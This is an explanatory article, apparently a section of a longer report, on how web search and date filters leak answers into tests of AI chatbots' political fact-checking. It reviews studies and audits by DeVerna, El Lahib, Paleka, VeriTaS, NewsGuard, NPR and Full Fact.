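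The check is hardest to apply to political rumors in a closed-book test, because a model has no basis for judging a claim about an invented politician in an invented town unless the researchers also supply evidence. A model can use Barron Trump's age to reject the rumor about his Senate run. Replacing his name with an invented one removes that information, so the model's answer might change even if its training data never included the verdict.

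Researchers could partly correct for this by running the check on both an old round of claims and a new one from after the model's cutoff. Background knowledge about politicians should help the model on both, so a much higher factor on the old round would be better evidence of leakage than a high factor alone.

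## What web search does to a test on new rumors

A model with a search tool writes a query, picks pages from the results, reads them and decides which to believe. It can go wrong at any of these steps. A test with search enabled measures how well the model carries them out, rather than what it says without information. But a verdict on the rumor may already be online, in which case the model only has to find it.

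One rumor claimed that a hole in Ventura County's ballot envelopes proved election rigging. In the rumor's first hours, a model searching for it might have found the viral post and some general pages about ballot envelopes. From October 26, 2026, it could also have found Lead Stories' verdict in a headline. The claim and the correct answer stayed the same, but a model could now pass the test by reading that headline.

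### How the verdict gets into the results

The most direct way for web search to give a model the answer is to find a published fact-check of the rumor. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. With search, two OpenAI models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 44% and 46% of their answers. Only about 64% of the answers had any links, so roughly seven in ten of those with links included that article. The models cited PolitiFact more than any other site, and FactCheck.org and Snopes were also near the top. The cited sites were mostly reliable. Judging by who had shared them on Twitter, they leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded.

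Search raised macro-F1 by 50 points for GPT-4o and 35 for GPT-4o mini. Two Gemini models did worse with search and almost never gave a link. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains moderate overall, considering that the fact-checks were on the web. They acknowledge that they did not test breaking news. The newest claims were from October 2024, months before the models searched for them.

They then supplied the fact-checks directly, using a database they built of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. For each claim, they gave the models the three, six or nine most similar summaries. The right summary was among the top six 98% of the time. Macro-F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o's reached 90%. The researchers conclude that models are held back mainly by a lack of good information, not by poor reasoning, but the task mostly required a model to spot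 the matching summary and copy its label. The result is more useful for showing how much leakage can raise scores, since a search tool that always found the fact-check would make almost any model look like a good fact-checker.

Later news can also reveal the answer. On the morning of November 2, 2026, it took some research to judge the rumor that a court had thrown out California ballots. By that night, any report on the Supreme Court's decision would have settled it.

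Copies of fact-checks are harder to track. The Associated Press's check of the envelope video also ran in the Salina Post, and Newsroom America summarised PolitiFact's verdict on the attack ad about Ashley Moody. Search engines add their own summaries in the snippet under each link and, increasingly, in an AI-written answer at the top of the page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* found that Google showed an AI answer for 27 of 30 questions about false stories. If a search tool passes such an answer to the model, the model can get a verdict without opening a page.

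### Why date filters leak

The usual defence is to show the model only pages from before a chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters do this. They took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each, they collected about 100 pages with the filter set to the day the question opened, and had gpt-oss-120b rate how much each page revealed about what happened later.

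| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggests the answer or gives it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's ratings matched human ones on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, so the percentages are approximate.

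El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways that later information got through. Some publishers had updated old pages, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had new links around an old article, such as a 2016 article with a snippet about a December 2023 missile launch. Some pages had the wrong date, including one that listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Pages could also reveal an answer by leaving something out. A CNN timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether one would start by 2024. A biography of Barron Trump updated long after November 2025 could similarly reveal the answer about the Senate rumor by not mentioning a campaign.

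To see how much this matters, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that gave the answer. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most, so almost all of the apparent benefit of search came from leakage. Clean pages should be more useful for rumors than for forecasts, because a rumor is often about something that has already happened or failed to happen.

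Date filters let through less later information when the cutoff date is recent. On Google, 46% of pages had later information for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. A researcher who tests a rumor within weeks should therefore have fewer leaks than one who tests it four years later.

Even when a date filter works perfectly and no page contains later information, the order of the results can hint at what later became important, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers present the effect of later events on the ranking as a strong suspicion, since they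 could not see how Google would have ranked the pages in 2018.

A second model can read the search results and discard any page that mentions later events. Paleka and colleagues point out that this filter misses some leaks and can also make a test too easy. For example, if a newspaper reports a false rumor as fact and corrects the article a week later, the second model will discard the corrected page, so the tested model never sees the mistake that misled readers at the time.

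### Blocked sites and frozen collections

Researchers can also block fact-checking sites, starting with a list of accredited fact-checkers. This removes the most direct way for the model to find a verdict, but other sites may still repeat it. Blocking politifact.com would not have hidden Newsroom America's summary, and blocking apnews.com would not have hidden the Salina Post. The search tool must also remove blocked sites from the results before the model sees them, or the headline and snippet will still reveal the verdict. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much blocking changes scores. Researchers could measure this by running the same claims with and without the block, then checking by hand how many of the remaining correct answers rely on a copy of a fact-check.

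Blocking also removes evidence that a real user would have. A chatbot that finds a good fact-check and relies on it is working as intended. The decision to block depends on whether the researcher is measuring how well a model investigates or how well a product serves its users.

The most thorough defence is to have the model search a *frozen collection* of pages, which researchers saved before the answer was known, instead of the live web. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. They describe one such system, from the group FutureSearch, that returns only saved pages but ranks them using live Google results, so later knowledge can still affect the order. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word matching or with an older model, and accept that the search may then be much worse.

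For a frozen collection, someone also has to save the pages while the rumor is new, and a page nobody saved is missing for good. If a model fails to find a county's explanation of its envelopes, the cause may be a poor query or a gap in the collection. LiveFact gives every model the same saved list of search results, which makes comparisons fair but tests only how models weigh evidence, not how they look for it. A frozen collection also can't be used to test a consumer chatbot that always searches the live web.

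### VeriTaS with search

Rothermel and colleagues retested their eight models on the claims from early 2026, giving each model a Google search tool it could use up to five times per claim. The tool dropped results dated on or after the day of the claim, then tried to download the top three remaining results. The table gives the average squared error without and with search, where 0 is perfect and always answering "uncertain" scores about 1.

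| Model | All claims: without / with | Sound claims: without / with | Compromised claims: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 / 0.183 | 0.572 / 0.161 | 0.337 / 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 / 0.275 | 1.097 / 0.371 | 0.167 / 0.173 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 / 0.318 | 1.404 / 0.393 | 0.373 / 0.240 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 / 0.353 | 1.179 / 0.544 | 0.240 / 0.166 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.675 / 0.360 | 1.059 / 0.277 | 0.290 / 0.438 |
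| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 / 0.388 | 1.210 / 0.643 | 0.049 / 0.132 |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 / 0.841 | 1.418 / 1.362 | 0.247 / 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 / 0.863 | 1.270 / 1.032 | 0.635 / 0.707 |

Six of the models improved a lot with web search. GPT-4o's error barely changed, but its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 59.6%. It seems to have become more decisive, making enough confident mistakes to offset the extra correct answers.

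Search reduced every model's error on sound claims but increased the error on compromised claims for five of the eight models (negligibly for Gemini 3 Flash). The date limit probably explains much of this. Most sound claims are corrected claims, which describe what really happened, so earlier news reports may confirm them. A new false rumor usually hasn't been refuted yet, so a search may find nothing, or pages that make the rumor seem plausible. The models also leaned towards disbelief without search, and reading real news on the subject may have weakened that tendency.

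Search also narrowed the gap between old and new claims. Without search, GPT-5.2's error was 0.18 higher on the early 2026 claims than on those from all 25 quarters; with search, it was 0.03 higher. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.12. Leakage may distort the remaining gap, since date filters let more leaked information through for older claims.

Rothermel and colleagues did not report how often their own date filter leaked, but the forecasting study allows a rough estimate. When Google returned any page in that study that gave the answer, about 2.6 of roughly 100 pages did. A model in VeriTaS reads at most 15 pages per claim. If those pages were drawn at random, the model would see an answer for about a third of such questions, or about 14% of all questions. Even if leakage cut Claude's error to zero on 14% of the claims, its overall error would fall by only about 0.06,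 and it fell by 0.27. The estimate could be too low, because top results are more relevant than random ones, or too high, because these claims were only months old. Still, leakage is unlikely to explain most of Claude's improvement.

How a system uses search matters as much as whether it has search. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.183 with the plain search tool and 0.282 inside the fact-checking program DEFAME. Inside Loki, another such program, its error was 1.638, worse than always answering "uncertain". Loki with Claude had a very low error on compromised claims (0.080) and a very high one on sound claims (3.195), about what it would get by calling 80% of the sound claims definitely false. On a test with only false rumors, it would have looked like the best of the systems with search.

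### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses only false claims. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round tests every chatbot on 10 false claims that are spreading online, with three prompts for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes that it is true, and a "malign actor" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the false claim with a warning still counts as misinformation.

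According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, because chatbots that used to cite their training cutoff or decline to answer now look things up and treat unreliable sites as credible. Such sites include the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

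Reputable outlets can mislead a chatbot too. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The airline and the tracking site both denied it, but the Telegraph and News.com.au had reported the story. When NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, six repeated it as fact. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, note that a chatbot cannot telephone the airline as a journalist would. The six chatbots could still have said that the reports all relied on a screenshot.

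The rise from 18% to 35% is less solid than it looks. The table adds NewsGuard's results from other rounds.

| Round | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The July 2024 figures come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the July 2025 figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The rate of false answers nearly doubled from August 2024 to August 2025, but fell by a third from July 2024 to July 2025. It rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025 alone, and the chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in a month.

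The likely reason is that each round has only 10 claims. If the 300 answers in a round were independent, the margin of error on the 17-point rise would be about 7 points. But a claim that fools one chatbot tends to fool others. In the extreme case, where all 30 answers to a claim are right or wrong together, the margin would be 38 points. The true margin is between these two figures, and the monthly swings suggest that the choice of claims matters a lot. That choice also varies by design. For example, NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) covered only disinformation from the Pravda network.

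Each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points of a single chatbot's rate. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, or from two answers to five. Perplexity's change is harder to dismiss. According to The Decoder, it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of those tested a year later.

The mix of prompts makes the rates hard to interpret. A chatbot that answered every honest question correctly but wrote propaganda whenever someone asked for it would score 33%. A chatbot that repeated a third of the false claims regardless of how people asked would get the same score. The first is open to misuse, while the second misinforms ordinary users. NewsGuard defends the mix on the grounds that real users include people with agendas and people who want to spread falsehoods. That is a good reason to test all three kinds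 of prompt and publish a separate rate for each.

The fall in refusals also complicates the comparison, because whether chatbots got worse depends on how much more harm a false answer does than no answer. Debunks rose by 14 percentage points over the year, so correct answers replaced refusals almost as often as false ones did. If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a false answer −1, the chatbots' average score barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.30. If a false answer scores −3, the average fell from −0.03 to −0.40.

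NewsGuard's explanation could still be right, and the VeriTaS results give it some support, since search made several models worse on false claims. But NewsGuard tested the chatbots a year apart, on different claims, and their developers had changed much more than search in between. A direct test would put the same claims to the same chatbot on the same day, with search on and off. It would also need true claims, so that a chatbot could not score well by denying everything.

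NewsGuard now runs the audit quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That rate is almost the same as in June 2025 and lower than in August 2025, but 10 claims per round are too few to show a trend. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May, but its announcement gives no overall rate.

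### A better result from NPR

In August 2026, NPR published a test, run with NewsGuard, that had more favourable results. They used 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. Six popular chatbots with web access debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

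NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it was correct at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the correct conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally because it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added six paragraphs in that it could find no official confirmation.

NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which few other tests do. It counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By a similar standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than both. So although search can mislead a chatbot, a person searching the web without one may do no better.

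NPR's results differ less from NewsGuard's than they seem to. NPR's figure of three-quarters matches the share of answers that debunked the claim in NewsGuard's July 2025 round. That round included malign prompts, and NPR left those out, which should have raised its figure. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), on a separate audit of six chatbots, reports "acute fragility under imperfect prompts", so wording can matter a lot.

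Timing probably helped as well. NPR collected its answers in mid-July, when some of the narratives were seven months old and reporters had had time to refute them. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, and warns that repeating an audit later will give different answers because chatbots start to cite new debunks. NPR's test therefore shows more about how chatbots handle recent propaganda, much of it probably already refuted, than about how they handle a rumor in its first days. Some of its questions are also less useful for a repeat test, because Microsoft's search engine no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company, and Google says that some answers have changed.

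### Asking just before the fact-check appears

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, avoids much of this problem with a simple method. Since February 2026, its reporters have written a neutral question for many of the claims they check and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article. They ask the same question again after the article is out.

When a model is first asked about a claim, a web search can't find Full Fact's verdict, copies or summaries of it, or later news, because none of these are online yet. The search engine ranks pages as it does for any user that day, so the test doesn't rely on a date filter. The reporters already know the answer and can mark the replies immediately. Some leakage is still possible, because another fact-checker may have published first, and the claim may have been circulating for days by the time Full Fact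 finishes its work.

Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before it published its article on the claim and six from afterwards. Many of the 33 involved several models. For example, two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT all said that an AI-generated image, supposedly of Earth from the Artemis II mission, was real. After publication, Grok used Full Fact's article to correct itself, but the same two Gemini models were still wrong. Grok also withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

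The drop from 33 entries to six gives some idea of how much a published fact-check can change the answers. If Full Fact repeated every question, a test run a week late would have missed most of the errors. Other reporting may have appeared in the meantime, so Full Fact's own articles may not account for the whole drop. Asking some questions twice before publication would show how much the answers vary without a published fact-check.

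Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so its count of errors can't be converted into an error rate. It is also unclear how many of the errors come from poor research. Of the 33 entries, 27 concern images or videos, and OpenAI objects that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the files. Some answers look like guesses about a picture the model could not see. When asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the back of a bus, and ChatGPT described a car boot sale.

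OpenAI and Google also object that Full Fact used developer access, which differs from the apps most people use, and Google adds that the Gemini models were out of date. These are fair points about how far the results apply to consumers. Google also says that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, after Full Fact had contacted it, the answers "consistently debunked" them. This defence is weaker, because by then Full Fact had probably published most of its articles and Gemini could have looked up the verdicts.
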